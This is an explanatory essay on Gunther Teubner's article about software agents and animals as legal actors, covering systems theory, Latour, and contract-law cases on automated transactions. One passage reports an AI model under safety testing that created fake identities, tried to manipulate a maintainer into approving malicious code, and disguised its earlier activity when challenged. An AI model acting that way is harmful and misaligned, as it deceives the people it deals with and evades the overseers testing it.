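# Gunther Teubner's "Rights of Non-Humans?": Software Agents and Animals as Legal Actors

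## The article and the two theories it combines

*Rights of Non-humans?* (2006) is an article by the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner about whether software and animals can be actors in law and politics. In Teubner's sense, an actor is an entity to which a social system, such as law or the economy, attributes events as that entity's acts. He argues that societies decide which entities count as actors, and that they can include non-humans without first establishing whether those non-humans have minds.

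The article appeared in the *Journal of Law and Society*, volume 33, issue 4, pages 497 to 521. Teubner delivered it as a lecture at the European University Institute in Florence on 17 January 2007, and the institute published the text (2007) in its Max Weber series. Teubner's *List of Publications* records a 2006 German version, whose title translates as "Electronic agents and great apes", and later translations into Italian, Portuguese and Chinese.

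Teubner specialises in the sociology of law and in private law, which covers contracts, companies and compensation for harm. According to the Accademia dei Lincei's profile, *Teubner, Gunther*, he was born in 1944 and held chairs in Bremen, Florence and London before moving to Frankfurt, where he taught from 1998 to 2009. Much of his earlier work applied Niklas Luhmann's sociology to law, so in this article he partly argues with a theory he had used for years.

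Two developments prompted the article. Environmentalists had begun to claim rights for nature, and computer programs had begun to make contracts. In 1972 the American lawyer Christopher Stone asked whether trees should have standing, meaning the right to bring a case in court. Teubner asks whether such entities are actors themselves, or whether the real actors are human groups expressing sympathy for them. His list of candidates starts with environmental associations, which he considers an easy case, and continues with future generations, animal species, plants, landscapes, languages and cultures.

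### The rats of Autun

Teubner opens with a trial of rats at Autun, in Burgundy. As he tells it, someone formally complained to the bishop's vicar in 1522 that the rats of the diocese had eaten and wantonly destroyed the barley crop. The vicar summoned the rats and appointed a local jurist, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them. Chassenée cited authorities from Moses to Virgil, but he won on procedure. The court could not decide how much time to give the rats to appear, adjourned without setting a date, and gave judgment for them by default.

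Chassenée spoke for the rats, but the rats were the party that won. Teubner makes the same point in a footnote defining a legal actor, where he says that when a representative acts on behalf of an entity, the entity is the actor. He uses the story more broadly to show that the circle of legal actors has varied through history. He attributes this variation to changes in how societies organise themselves, not to the progress of science. It has also affected human beings, and he gives slaves and women as examples.

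Teubner's account of the trial comes from secondary sources rather than the records. It is an abridged excerpt from a 1995 article by the legal scholar William Ewald, who relied on two older works, a book by Edward Evans (1906) and an article by Walter Hyde (1916). Evans was guarded about the story, and the passage that First Things reprints in *Crime Rats* begins with "It is said". Later retellings disagree about details. *The Bizarre History of Animals On Trial*, a popular account, dates the case to 1510, and CCEL's *Campaign against the Vaudois of Mérindol and Cabrières*, a chapter of church history, has mice instead of rats. Grunge's *Inside Barthelemy De Chasseneuz's Trial Of The Rats* reports that most modern historians think the story apocryphal, but this is weak evidence because it is a popular article repeating another website's claim.

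The legal historian Colin Frank gives a better reason for caution. He does not discuss Autun, but in *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide* he checks another of Evans's cases, a pig supposedly convicted in 1266 of eating a child at Fontenay-aux-Roses, near Paris. According to the surviving accounts, a steward burned the pig in the "cour", which Frank reads as a courtyard rather than a court. He finds no mention of a charge or a hearing. He adds that nearly everyone who wrote on animal trials after Evans relied heavily on him, and he calls for similar checks on the other cases. So the figure of more than two hundred well-recorded trials, which Teubner repeats, also deserves some caution.

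So the Autun trial is best taken as a traditional story about a real lawyer. The historical claim does not depend on it. *The Legal Person and Its Other*, a comparative study of who has counted as a person in law, describes Athenian proceedings against animals, and against stones or iron bars that had killed someone. It also documents the many human beings to whom law denied full personhood, which is the firmer half of the evidence. The study gives Teubner less support on motive. It reports the historian Peter Dinzelbacher's suggestion that medieval authorities tried animals partly to bring all of life under their rule, whereas Teubner explains the treatment of non-humans as persons by a need to cope with uncertainty. Both motives may have been at work, but the trials alone do not support Teubner's explanation over Dinzelbacher's.

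### The view that only individuals act

Teubner contrasts this varied history with methodological individualism, which he regards as the modern orthodoxy. This is the doctrine that social science must explain every social event by the choices of individual human beings. On this view, putting a rat on trial is superstition, and saying that a company "decides" something is a figure of speech.

Lawyers treat companies and states as legal persons, that is, as holders of rights and duties. Economists who study law instead describe the company as a nexus of contracts made by shareholders, managers, lenders and employees, and treat its name as a convenient abbreviation for the whole bundle. In their view, if the company sues a supplier, certain individuals are pursuing claims under those contracts, and the legal person is at best a useful fiction.

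The view's obvious strength is that whenever a company does something, some human being can be found doing it. Teubner replies that reducing organisations to people loses something, because organisations develop strategies and preferences of their own, which do not match those of their members, managers or owners. He admits in a footnote that this is controversial. If he is right, though, organisations are already non-human actors that nobody finds strange, and the question becomes how they came to be actors.

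### Luhmann's collective actor

Teubner turns for the answer to Luhmann, whose theory starts from the premise that society consists of communications rather than people. A communication is an event that someone understands as another's utterance of some information, and a social system is a chain of such events in which each one gives rise to the next. Langford (2025), in *Between social science and cognitive science*, traces the idea to the neurobiologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used the word autopoiesis for a system that produces itself out of its own elements. Luhmann applied the word to minds and societies. A mind produces thoughts out of thoughts, and a social system produces communications out of communications. Neither can become part of the other. Human beings, including their bodies and minds, belong to the environment of society, though society depends on them.

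In Teubner's summary of Luhmann, a collective actor is "not a group of people but a series of messages". A series of messages becomes an actor when it both communicates about itself, which gives it a description of itself, and has communications attributed to that self-description as its actions.

In a company that makes bicycles, orders, minutes, invoices and emails circulate all day. Some of these messages concern the company as a whole, such as those about its name, its articles of association, the annual report or "our policy" on returns, and they make up its self-description. Attribution happens when, for example, a purchasing manager emails a supplier for ten thousand chains. The supplier records an order from the company and bills the company, and the accounts department pays the bill as the company's debt. The order still stands if the manager resigns the next morning. If she buys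 a birthday cake with her own money, nobody enters it in the company's books, so only the order counts as an act of the company.

On this account, whether something is an actor depends on whether the social systems around it treat it as the author of acts, not on its own properties. It therefore makes no difference whether the bicycle company has a mind. Teubner gives the example of states, which take the form they do because the international system of war and peace deals only with entities organised to speak as one. Similarly, firms are collectives because markets deal with them as collectives.

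Langford explains that for Teubner the legal person is a product of law's communication, even when there is a human being behind it. A court never has access to a litigant's thoughts. It deals with a "claimant" or a "buyer", a construct to which it attributes intentions and acts. This construct has real effects on the person concerned, and Langford calls it a "real fiction". Teubner and the economist Michael Hutter developed the idea in 2000. The rest of the article depends on it. If even human beings enter law as constructs, then being human is no longer what qualifies an entity to be an actor.

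Luhmann did not draw that conclusion. As Teubner presents him, he accepted only human beings and social systems as actors, because only they can be presumed to process meaning. In his view, artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning. Organisations, unlike rats, had also proved themselves historically as actors.

### Latour's wider politics

The French sociologist Bruno Latour, whom Teubner thanks for comments on the text, had no such reservation. He wrote about the ecological crisis, and he thought politics could not deal with it while admitting only human beings and their organisations. Political ecology, in his sense, concerns associations that include "regulations, equipment, consumers, institutions, habits, calves, cows, pigs". Anything that affects what others do is a candidate for inclusion, once scientists have found a way to make its effect visible.

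In Teubner's account of Latour, advocates must first present a new candidate for open political debate. The candidate is then formally admitted or rejected, depending on whether it can live peacefully with the existing members. A river or a herd does not have to argue its own case, because it can take part in association with humans who speak. Teubner relies heavily on the terms Latour developed for this, "actants" and "hybrids", to say which non-humans qualify.

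Each theory supplies something the other lacks. Luhmann explains precisely how an entity becomes an actor, but applies this explanation to few kinds of entity. Latour includes many more kinds, but says less about how differently a court, a market and a parliament would treat them.

### The three theses

Teubner's own position consists of three claims. The first is that people treat non-humans as actors to cope with uncertainty. Suppose a trader deals with a pricing program whose workings she cannot inspect. She could try to establish what causes its outputs, but she would probably fail. She could instead make an offer, see what comes back, and adjust. She would then be treating the program as someone whose choices depend on hers, just as hers depend on its choices. Luhmann's tradition calls this situation double contingency, and Teubner calls the switch to it personification. Personification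 does not make the trader more certain, but it lets her work on what to try next instead of on causes she cannot determine. Teubner adds that it is only one strategy among many and works only under certain conditions.

Teubner then argues, against Luhmann, that there is no compelling reason to personify only human beings and organisations. Personifying other non-humans is, he writes, "a social reality today and a political necessity for the future". The first claim is empirical, and contract law offers some support for it because it already gives effect to bargains struck between computers. The second needs further argument, because a practice can exist without being necessary. Teubner draws on Latour to argue that the ecological crisis has made political choices so uncertain that societies may have to experiment with new actors. This is a reason to try personifying other non-humans, but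 it does not show that doing so is necessary.

Teubner argues, against Latour, that law, politics, the economy and science each admit new actors on their own terms. He sees little evidence of a single society-wide debate in which this could be decided for all of them. The results already differ; social movements, for example, are powerful in politics but are not legal persons. Labour unions were in the same position at the start of the twentieth century, when corporations had long had full legal status. A program could therefore be an actor in a financial market but not in religion. Even within law, Teubner expects animals and software to receive status for opposite reasons.

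None of the three claims rests on consciousness or the capacity to suffer, which separates Teubner from most defenders of animal rights. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, for instance, whose work *The Legal Person and Its Other* discusses, hold that animals have inviolable rights because they are sentient and experience the world subjectively. Teubner takes no position on that. He thinks non-humans lack the psychic competences of human beings but can be actors anyway. On his account, the capacity to feel is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program or an animal to become an actor. The article does not offer animals' pain as a reason to protect them.

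The article is theoretical and offers no draft statute or test that a judge could apply. It ends with the open question of whether transactions run by electronic agents can be brought back under human control. Teubner does not set out a procedure, but his argument implies an order in which a court or legislator would have to make decisions. They would first decide whether the entity counts as an actor in the setting at hand. If it does, they would choose its legal status, which may fall well short of full legal personality. When the entity causes damage, they would also have to decide who pays. The article touches on this last problem only briefly, but Teubner and the legal scholar Anna Beckers discussed it at length in a 2021 book.

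## Deciding whether a non-human counts as an actor

A court or legislator applying Teubner's account would first ask whether people deal with the entity as an actor, and whether doing so works. Teubner breaks personification into three assumptions, which he also calls fictions and which can be useful without being true.

People first treat the entity as a black box, giving up on working out its internal processes and watching how it reacts to what they do. They then assume double contingency, which means they stop looking for the causes of a reaction and treat it as a choice that takes their own choices into account. Finally, they assume addressability and treat the entity as able to receive and answer messages. People usually then attribute other qualities to it as well, such as free will, a wish to survive, a view of the world and empathy.

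Teubner's example is playing chess with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He gives it only a sentence, but it can illustrate all three assumptions. Suppose a strong amateur plays against Deep Blue. She cannot follow the enormous number of positions it evaluates, so she treats it as a black box, offers a pawn and sees what happens. When she asks herself what it will do if she castles, she assumes double contingency. Her move depends on the reply she expects, and the program chooses its moves by working through her possible replies. When she takes the capture of her pawn as an answer to her offer, she treats the computer as addressable. Chess requires very little addressability because moves are the only messages, and she does not have to assume that Deep Blue has empathy.

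Like the trader with the pricing program, she has replaced uncertainty about causes with uncertainty about how her opponent will respond, which she can test with each move. Teubner describes this as uncertainty about which questions to ask the other side, and points out that people also face it with each other.

Personification is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. Teubner acknowledges the similarity in a footnote and distinguishes the two by their purpose. Dennett aims to predict rational action, while personification helps people decide how to act themselves, whether or not the other side is rational. If the chess computer Deep Blue makes a move that looks absurd, the prediction has failed, but an amateur playing against it can still respond to the move. The difference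 is probably narrower than Teubner suggests, since the amateur could hardly choose a response without some expectation of what will follow. It still matters in practice, because on Teubner's account nobody has to show that a program is rational before treating it as an actor.

### Luhmann's objection and the actant

Luhmann would not have accepted the chess computer Deep Blue as an actor, because he thought that computers manipulate symbols without forming meaning. Teubner explains that social systems normally set demanding conditions before they treat something as a person. They must have reason to assume that whatever they address understands and expects others to understand too, and they must respond to what it contributes. Organisations can meet these conditions because they consist of communications, which already carry meaning.

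Teubner largely concedes the point and lowers the requirement to that of Latour's actant, which needs no understanding, reflection or empathy. The requirement still includes double contingency and what Latour calls recalcitrance, a resistance that existing scientific knowledge cannot overcome. When scientists cannot predict how a thing will behave, they can treat it as having alternatives and test it by experiment. At minimum, Latour requires that the thing change what other actors do, in trials that someone can list. The amateur could show that Deep Blue meets this condition by playing it repeatedly, varying her opening and recording the replies.

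Luhmann could accept all of this and still deny that the computer forms meaning. Teubner's point is that people can deal successfully with machines without settling that question. But recalcitrance depends on what scientists currently know, so his solution has the odd consequence that an entity could stop being an actant because someone had explained it, even though neither the entity nor people's dealings with it had changed.

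### When an output counts as communication

An actant must do more than resist to count as a partner in communication. Teubner's test comes from Luhmann's definition of communication as a combination of information, utterance and understanding. Hail on the roof gives a householder information about the weather, but she does not take it as anyone's utterance. Suppose the bicycle company's purchasing manager asks a supplier's ordering program for chains, and it replies that none will be available before March. The manager can distinguish what the reply contains from the fact that the program gave it. She can then continue the exchange by doubting the reply, asking about another brand or reducing her order. Teubner concludes that if people can understand a non-human's outputs in this way, a genuine but asymmetric social system has emerged between them. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*,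 a German article on liability for software, applied the same test to software agents and reached the same result.

Teubner compares communication with non-humans to prayer, which he calls a borderline case of communication. Believers address God and understand certain events as answers, and the communication continues whatever God's "reality status". The fiction that the other side can communicate makes up for any deficit in its ability to do so. The comparison explains why Teubner does not need to look inside the machine, but it also shows how permissive his test is. He notes that earlier legal cultures presupposed communication with intestines and the flight of birds, and an augur's reading of a flock as a message from the gods would seem to pass the test. The test therefore identifies what a society treats as communication, but gives a legislator no reason to endorse the practice.

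The sociologist Elena Esposito also starts from Luhmann but is more cautious. Her *Artificial Communication?* (2017) argues that algorithms became effective when their designers stopped trying to reproduce human thought, much as people learned to fly once they stopped building machines with flapping wings. Translation programs, for instance, translate Chinese without knowing Chinese. In her view, these programs reproduce the ability to communicate, and comparing them with intelligence is a distraction. Her later book, *Artificial Communication*, develops the same proposal.

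Esposito also explains where the machine's apparent choices come from. The machine may only be returning the user's own contingency in a revised form, which Esposito calls virtual contingency. But self-learning algorithms draw on what very many people have written and done online, so they can produce information that was never in anybody's mind and that surprises the user as a human partner might. Teubner calls the result communication in the strict sense. Esposito leaves open whether Luhmann's concept of communication should cover it or whether sociologists need another one. Her caution seems justified, because knowing that an exchange works does not tell us which concept fits it.

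In a reply to Teubner's 2019 article, the sociologist Alfons Bora offers a more exact way of identifying an addressee. His *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019) examines words such as "I" and "you", which linguists call shifters because their reference changes with the speaker. If one party says "I" and the other answers with "I", the word now refers to the second party, and this shift identifies the new speaker within the conversation. Bora is interested in whether software can take its turn so that this shift occurs, and he thinks it can. He considers it irrelevant whether the software has a will. He extends the argument to writing, where pronouns let readers infer an author they have never met.

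Bora is less comfortable with Teubner's use of the word "action" for networks of interacting programs. Calling something an action attributes it to an actor, and such networks may have no identifiable actor. He suggests that law then constructs an address of its own, like the vanishing point in a perspective drawing. This keeps the search for causes from going on forever, but it does not turn the flow of messages into a collective actor.

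### What conversational AI changes

The machines Teubner considered in 2006 included ticket machines and contracting programs, whose users had to supply most of the conversation. The conversational AI systems of 2025 and 2026 answer in whole sentences, refer to themselves as "I" and respond to objections. They would easily pass both Teubner's test and Bora's. Their users also tend to make the three assumptions in reverse order. They start by talking to the system, and may think of it as a black box only when an answer goes wrong.

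More strikingly, the machine may now adapt its messages to a particular person's expected reaction. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. During cybersecurity testing, Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos 5 researched the human maintainers of a piece of software and created several fake identities. It then tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer who asked what these contributors wanted would have been assuming double contingency, and correctly, because the model was choosing its messages according to what the maintainer might accept.

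The same incident shows a difficulty with identifying actors by their addresses. The maintainer would have encountered several apparent contributors, each with a name and a way of speaking, while the institute's testers attributed everything to one model. Teubner could reply that attributions change as communication continues. He says that persons acquire a biography as others gain experience of dealing with them, and an investigation could merge several biographies into one. A court would still have to decide which attribution to adopt, and each identity's ability to hold a conversation would not help it decide.

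Langford's recent work on systems theory also bears on Luhmann's objection. Langford explains that, in Luhmann's theory of knowledge, a system constructs information internally rather than receiving it from outside. If so, communication would construct the information in a chatbot's message just as it constructs the information in a colleague's email, and the absence of meaning inside the machine would matter less than Luhmann supposed. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because Luhmann's list of systems that can observe, which Langford quotes, includes living systems, consciousness and communication but not machines.

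Fourie cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who concluded in 2025 that current language models are not agents. They used a definition from biology, under which an agent maintains its own boundaries, has norms that arise from the conditions of its own existence, and actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. Teubner could accept their conclusion because it is about how an entity is organised, while he is asking how social systems treat it.

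### Hybrids

Many non-humans, such as rivers, cannot hold a conversation. For these cases Teubner adopts Latour's idea of the hybrid, an association that pools its members' abilities. The non-human contributes its recalcitrance and the humans their communicative skills. Examples would be an environmental group speaking for a river, or a purchasing manager working with a program that ranks suppliers and proposes prices.

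Teubner considers the objection that if only the humans in a hybrid visibly act, then they are the actors. He replies that the non-human influences them so strongly that they no longer act simply for themselves. They act for the association, as managers act for a company. Managers may pursue their own interests at the company's expense, so company law imposes duties on directors and limits the company's powers. People who speak for a river might also pursue their own agenda. Teubner thinks similar safeguards could help, and mentions the check in class actions on whether a claimant really represents the group.

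The philosopher Velasquez, whose work Fourie summarises, makes the same objection about companies. It weakens Teubner's position less than one might expect, because Teubner already holds that any actor is a product of attribution.

Teubner also makes the stronger claim that a hybrid develops its own view of the world, order of preferences, social needs and political interests. Attribution alone cannot support this. He derives it from the way humans and non-humans continually disturb each other within the association, and supports it mainly by comparison with companies. But their influence on each other is not enough to show that the hybrid has preferences of its own. If the program steers the manager towards cheap suppliers, the preference for cheapness may belong to her, to the company or to whoever designed the program. Teubner's one concrete example of the non-human's influence is electronic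 contracting without any human participation, which is a curious choice because it leaves out the human half of the hybrid.

The comparison with companies is also weak in an important respect, because a manager and her program may have no decision procedure beyond her habit of accepting its first suggestion. Fourie reports Peter French's argument that a corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisational chart and rules for reaching decisions, which combines individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. Christian List, whom Fourie also discusses, requires a group agent to represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and to be able to act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures. The manager and her program may not even meet Luhmann's conditions for a collective actor, because the pair has no description of itself and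 the supplier attributes the order to the company.

Some hybrids may well have preferences of their own. Good evidence would be that the manager and program together choose differently from either alone, and that the pattern persists when a new manager takes over. Teubner offers no such evidence. When he returned to hybrids in 2019, he again relied on the comparison with organisations and conceded that the matter was uncertain.

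### The problem of proto-meaning

Teubner's treatment of inner properties has a similar gap. Although he rejects tests such as having a mind, he restricts successful interaction to actants "to whom the capacity for dealing with proto-meaning can be ascribed", and names adaptable software agents and domesticated animals. He takes the term proto-meaning from the sociologist Lorentzen and does not define it. It presumably refers to something like a sheepdog's response to a whistle, which is more than a mechanical reaction but less than understanding a sentence.

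If proto-meaning is a capacity the dog really has, Teubner has reintroduced a test based on inner properties. If it is only something people ascribe, it excludes very little, because people also talk to their cars. The best solution is probably to separate two questions that he treats as one. People can attribute actions to anything, but doing so is useful only if the entity responds in ways they can build on. The shepherd can whistle again, see the dog adjust and correct it further. A landscape does not respond in this way, which would explain why it needs a hybrid. On this reading, proto-meaning is a condition for useful attribution that people can observe from outside. Teubner's account remains consistent, but a judge would still have to examine what the entity can do.

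In later work, from 2019, Teubner proposed that software acts autonomously in law when it decides under uncertainty, which requires three conditions. Its programming must require it to choose between alternatives, it must choose by optimising several criteria, and its programmer must be unable to predict its behaviour or explain it afterwards, and able only to correct it after the event. These conditions don't refer to consciousness, but they mostly concern how the software works and what its makers know about it, not how people treat it. Deep Blue, Teubner's own example of an actant, might fail the third condition if its engineers could trace a move afterwards.

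The legal scholar Marietta Auer objected to this criterion in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019). She argued that unpredictability is only a technical risk, like those in road traffic and the planning of buildings, and that Teubner does not explain why it should mark the threshold of autonomy. She also objected to his statement that software agents "actually" appear as actors. A theory may construct them as actors, she wrote, but it does not follow that they are. Teubner can answer the second objection, because his theory treats companies and human litigants as constructs too, but he has no comparable answer to the first. Decision under uncertainty may be a sensible place for lawyers to draw the line, but they would need to defend that choice by its consequences.

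Teubner's use of degrees of agency is open to a related criticism. In 2006 he adopted Werner Rammert's scale, which runs from causation through contingency to intentionality. Bora reports the sociologist Florian Muhle's objection that such graded concepts depend, with little disguise, on the entity's own nature. Muhle argues instead that only communication can personify an entity. This would be more consistent with Teubner's starting point, but he would then be unable to explain why communication works better with a sheepdog than with a mountain.

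### Agency without responsibility

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, explicitly accepts degrees of agency and ranks agents by their intelligence and by their autonomy, which she understands as the ability to operate without outside intervention. She counts a chess program as an agent because it pursues a goal by suitable means. She answers the objection that its programmers really make the decisions by saying that they cannot directly determine which move it will choose, and that it plays far better than they do. She grants that the software determines the moves, but adds that if determinism is true, something similar holds for human beings, and nobody denies on that ground that humans are agents.

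Misselhorn disagrees with Teubner about what this agency amounts to. In her view, a machine's status as an agent depends on others, but a human being's does not. Her example is a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help, which she regards as a basic form of moral agency. If humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, it would lose that status, because nobody would be left to ascribe it. The last surviving human being would still be a full moral agent. Teubner's theory makes everyone's status depend on others, so it implies that neither would be an actor once communication had ended, although the human being would still have a mind.

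*Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), a reply to Teubner, concentrated on agency and responsibility. A 2024 essay by the same author argues that machines can have agency but not moral responsibility, because they lack the consciousness, free will and intentionality that responsibility requires. The essay calls "agency without responsibility" the central mark of AI systems.

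Misselhorn's argument does not prevent a court from treating a program as an actor. Teubner observes that law's criteria for action and responsibility differ drastically from those of psychology and medicine. Fourie similarly separates moral agency from legal agency, which he defines as the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A company, for example, can owe damages without feeling guilt. But if Misselhorn is right, a judge who finds that a program made a decision cannot infer from this that the program is to blame for it, or that the people who built and used the program are not.

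## Deciding what legal status to give

People may treat a program as an actor in a market or a conversation without giving it any legal status. Teubner's main evidence that lawyers already treat machines as more than tools comes from contracts. Lawyers traditionally explained a contract as a meeting of minds, but that explanation doesn't fit a passenger buying a tram ticket from a machine, because the machine has no mind.

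### How lawyers upheld contracts made through machines

German lawyers found four ways around the problem. The boldest was the de facto contract, proposed by Günter Haupt in 1941, under which the passenger owes the fare because she took part in a standard transaction, whatever anyone intended. A critic called the idea a nuclear bomb of legal thought because it removed intention from the centre of contract law. Most German lawyers came to prefer unjust enrichment, under which the contract may be invalid but the passenger must still pay the ordinary fare for the benefit she received.

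Other lawyers relied on good faith, arguing that a passenger who boards while announcing that she refuses to pay cannot rely on the announcement, because her conduct contradicts it. The least conspicuous solution was to combine the ticket machine's operations with the acts of its owner. The tram company is a legal person that can intend things, so lawyers could treat the machine's offer as the company's.

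Teubner argues that all four solutions reduce the mental capacities a contracting partner needs, openly in the de facto contract and covertly in the last three. This fairly describes what happened to the passenger's intentions, but it is less convincing about the machine, because the tram company has decided to carry people at a posted fare and none of the four solutions requires the ticket machine to decide anything. Teubner concedes in a footnote that computers are not parties to these contracts. He is interested in whether they act as agents, or as something like agents, for the people who are.

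That question became harder to avoid once computers acted for both sides of a contract. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The rule prevents a company from escaping a contract by arguing that nobody there intended it. Teubner thinks lawyers must therefore either attribute intentions to electronic agents, as they do to companies, or accept contracts with no intention behind them.

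The statute's drafters saw less of a dilemma. In their official comment, they describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold whoever employs it responsible for the results, but they add that programs might one day act autonomously and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Teubner's own definition of a legal actor, under which the rats of Autun won their case and their lawyer did not, also supports the drafters' view, because if a program orders chains for a bicycle company, the company is the actor.

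### Messenger or agent

In German law, the choice of category has practical consequences. Suppose the bicycle company's ordering program orders ten thousand chains when the company needs one thousand. If the program is simply the company's property, lawyers would treat the order as a mistake in calculation, and the company would have to take the chains. If the program is a messenger, it has garbled the company's declaration. Section 120 of the German Civil Code then allows the company to rescind the contract, undoing it as if it had never existed.

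An agent, unlike a messenger, makes its own declaration, which takes legal effect for the principal. A court that classed the program as an agent would therefore have to ask whether the program itself had made a mistake. Teubner thinks a program can make one, at least where different programs handle the contract terms and the facts. If the stock program recorded nine thousand chains in the warehouse and the ordering program acted as though there were none, the discrepancy could take the place of a human's false belief. In later work he favoured treating such programs as agents.

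### Two German rulings on price errors

Teubner cites two decisions of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, as contradictory answers to these questions. Ackermann (2013) sets out the facts of the later one, from January 2005. An employee of an online shop priced a laptop at 2,650 euros and entered the figure in the shop's stock system. Software copied the price to the website, but a fault changed it to 245 euros. A customer ordered the laptop at that price. The shop's system automatically confirmed receipt of the order and then sent an email saying that the dispatch department was processing it. The laptop arrived a few days later with an invoice for 245 euros.

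The court treated the web page as an invitation to make offers, the order as the customer's offer and the second email as the shop's acceptance, so there was a contract at 245 euros. But the court allowed the shop to rescind it. In the judges' view, a fault in transferring the price was no different from a slip of the pen or a typing error by the seller, and the error still had effect when the shop sent its acceptance.

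Ackermann finds this last step obscure because the acceptance email did not mention a price, and whoever was responsible for the automatic emails probably had no belief about the price. He concludes that the court, without noticing, attributed an earlier error in the process to the seller. He still defends the result, arguing that the law of mistake should neither punish nor reward a business for dividing up its work. The software could have corrupted the price just as easily if one person had entered it and sent the acceptance.

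In the earlier ruling, from July 1998, the court refused to let a bidder rescind because of his own calculation error. In the simplified version that Rüfner gives students in *Rechtsgeschäftslehre 5*, a joiner offered to do extensive work on a public building for a flat price of 150,000 euros, and wrote thirteen days later that he had miscalculated his bid. According to Fleischer (2001), in *Der Kalkulationsirrtum*, the underlying doctrine goes back to a 1903 decision, in which Germany's highest court at the time held that an arithmetical slip made before the offer was not part of the declaration.

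The two rulings are easier to reconcile than Teubner suggests. In the laptop case, someone had decided on 2,650 euros, and the software changed the price that was communicated. In the tender case, the bidder meant to submit the figure in the bid but had reached it through an error. The Stuttgart court of appeal cited both rulings together in OLG Stuttgart (2024), a dispute over bids to build a stormwater basin. A bidder using ready-made calculation modules had quoted steel at 1.36 euros, a price per kilogram, where the tender asked for a price per tonne. The court classed this as a calculation error, which would not have entitled the bidder to rescind, and added that it makes no essential difference if the software caused a miscalculation.

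So German judges have not had to decide whether a program can be mistaken. They compare the outcome with what a human being had decided, and treat the software as part of how that decision was transmitted. Oddly, this means that the more a company leaves to its software, the harder it becomes to escape the result. If a program had itself chosen 245 euros after analysing demand, there would have been no earlier figure for it to distort, and the shop would probably have had to honour the price.

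### Singapore and the United Nations model law

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, involved programs on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its market data. B2C2's algorithm then used a fallback price its programmer had set for such a situation, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

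Under the common law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew of it. The court had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs had made the trades. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program up to the trades. They found he had not known that the other side would be trading under a mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken them. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

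Both approaches focus on a person, real or hypothetical, rather than on the software. The majority could do this because the algorithm was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. With a system that learns, the programmer's beliefs may do very little to explain a particular trade. The trial judge had left open how courts should treat a program that could be said to have a mind of its own.

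In 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law adopted the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states may choose to enact. It supports the validity of contracts that automated systems form without human review. Between the parties, it attributes a system's actions according to whatever procedure they have agreed on or, if they have agreed on none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It also bars a party from relying on an action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known this. Fleischer argues similarly that a party who notices and exploits the other side's calculation error deserves no protection, because it could have pointed out the error at no extra cost.

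Neither the Singapore court nor the Model Law treats software as a legal actor in Teubner's sense. Both accept that a system can take specific actions that no human chose, but they attribute the results to someone other than the system. His evidence from contracts shows that a machine can play a legally effective role without having legal status, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws.

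### Status confined to one field

It does fit rather well with Teubner's argument against Latour that each field admits actors on its own terms. Teubner finds that Latour wavers about where society admits new members, treating political ecology sometimes as one specialised debate among several and sometimes as a great assembly where all the professions contribute to a common decision. Teubner sees little evidence for the first and thinks the second even less realistic. In his view, each field has its own way of proposing candidates and a separate way of selecting among them.

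Teubner's best example is the social movement, which can bring down a policy but cannot sue or be held liable. This would be hard to explain if society as a whole made a single decision about who counts as an actor. Conversely, constitutional lawyers grant firms fundamental rights, while some economists deny that firms are actors at all.

Teubner explains the differences by what people in each field need to know. People in markets need to know an actor's preferences, and an adaptable program can supply something that serves as preferences. Lawyers need to know which protected interests are at stake, and an environmental group can state those of an animal species. He therefore thinks a program that succeeds in some markets might also succeed in court, but probably not in politics.

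Legal status also comes in degrees. Teubner lists distinctions that lawyers already use, such as those between a mere interest and a full right, between limited and full capacity to act, and between agency, representation and trust. A legislator could let the ordering program bind the bicycle company up to a fixed sum without letting it own property or sue. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, similarly point out that associations, funds and even ships have legal personhood without the whole range of human rights. For software, they propose first stretching existing law, then granting limited personhood combined with strict liability, and in the long term considering full personhood. Teubner's partial status, by contrast, need not be a step towards a fuller one.

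A legal status may not stay within the limits a legislator sets. Teubner raises this objection himself, since political and economic pressure plainly shaped the legal person. He replies that each field responds to demands from the others but translates them into its own terms, which produces more variety rather than a common standard. The history of companies only partly supports him. They received legal personality largely in order to trade, but they now also claim constitutional rights and negotiate with governments. A legislator who gives software a narrow commercial status should expect pressure to widen it.

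### Does communication imply legal capacity?

Auer argues that even if Teubner is right that a company is a series of messages, it does not follow that the law must recognise such a series as a legal person. Product liability, for example, applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and being subject to it does not turn a manufacturer into a legal person. She adds that if every genuine social system had to have rights, ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would have to have them too. Given a choice between artificial systems and nature, she would favour forests, ponds and mudflats.

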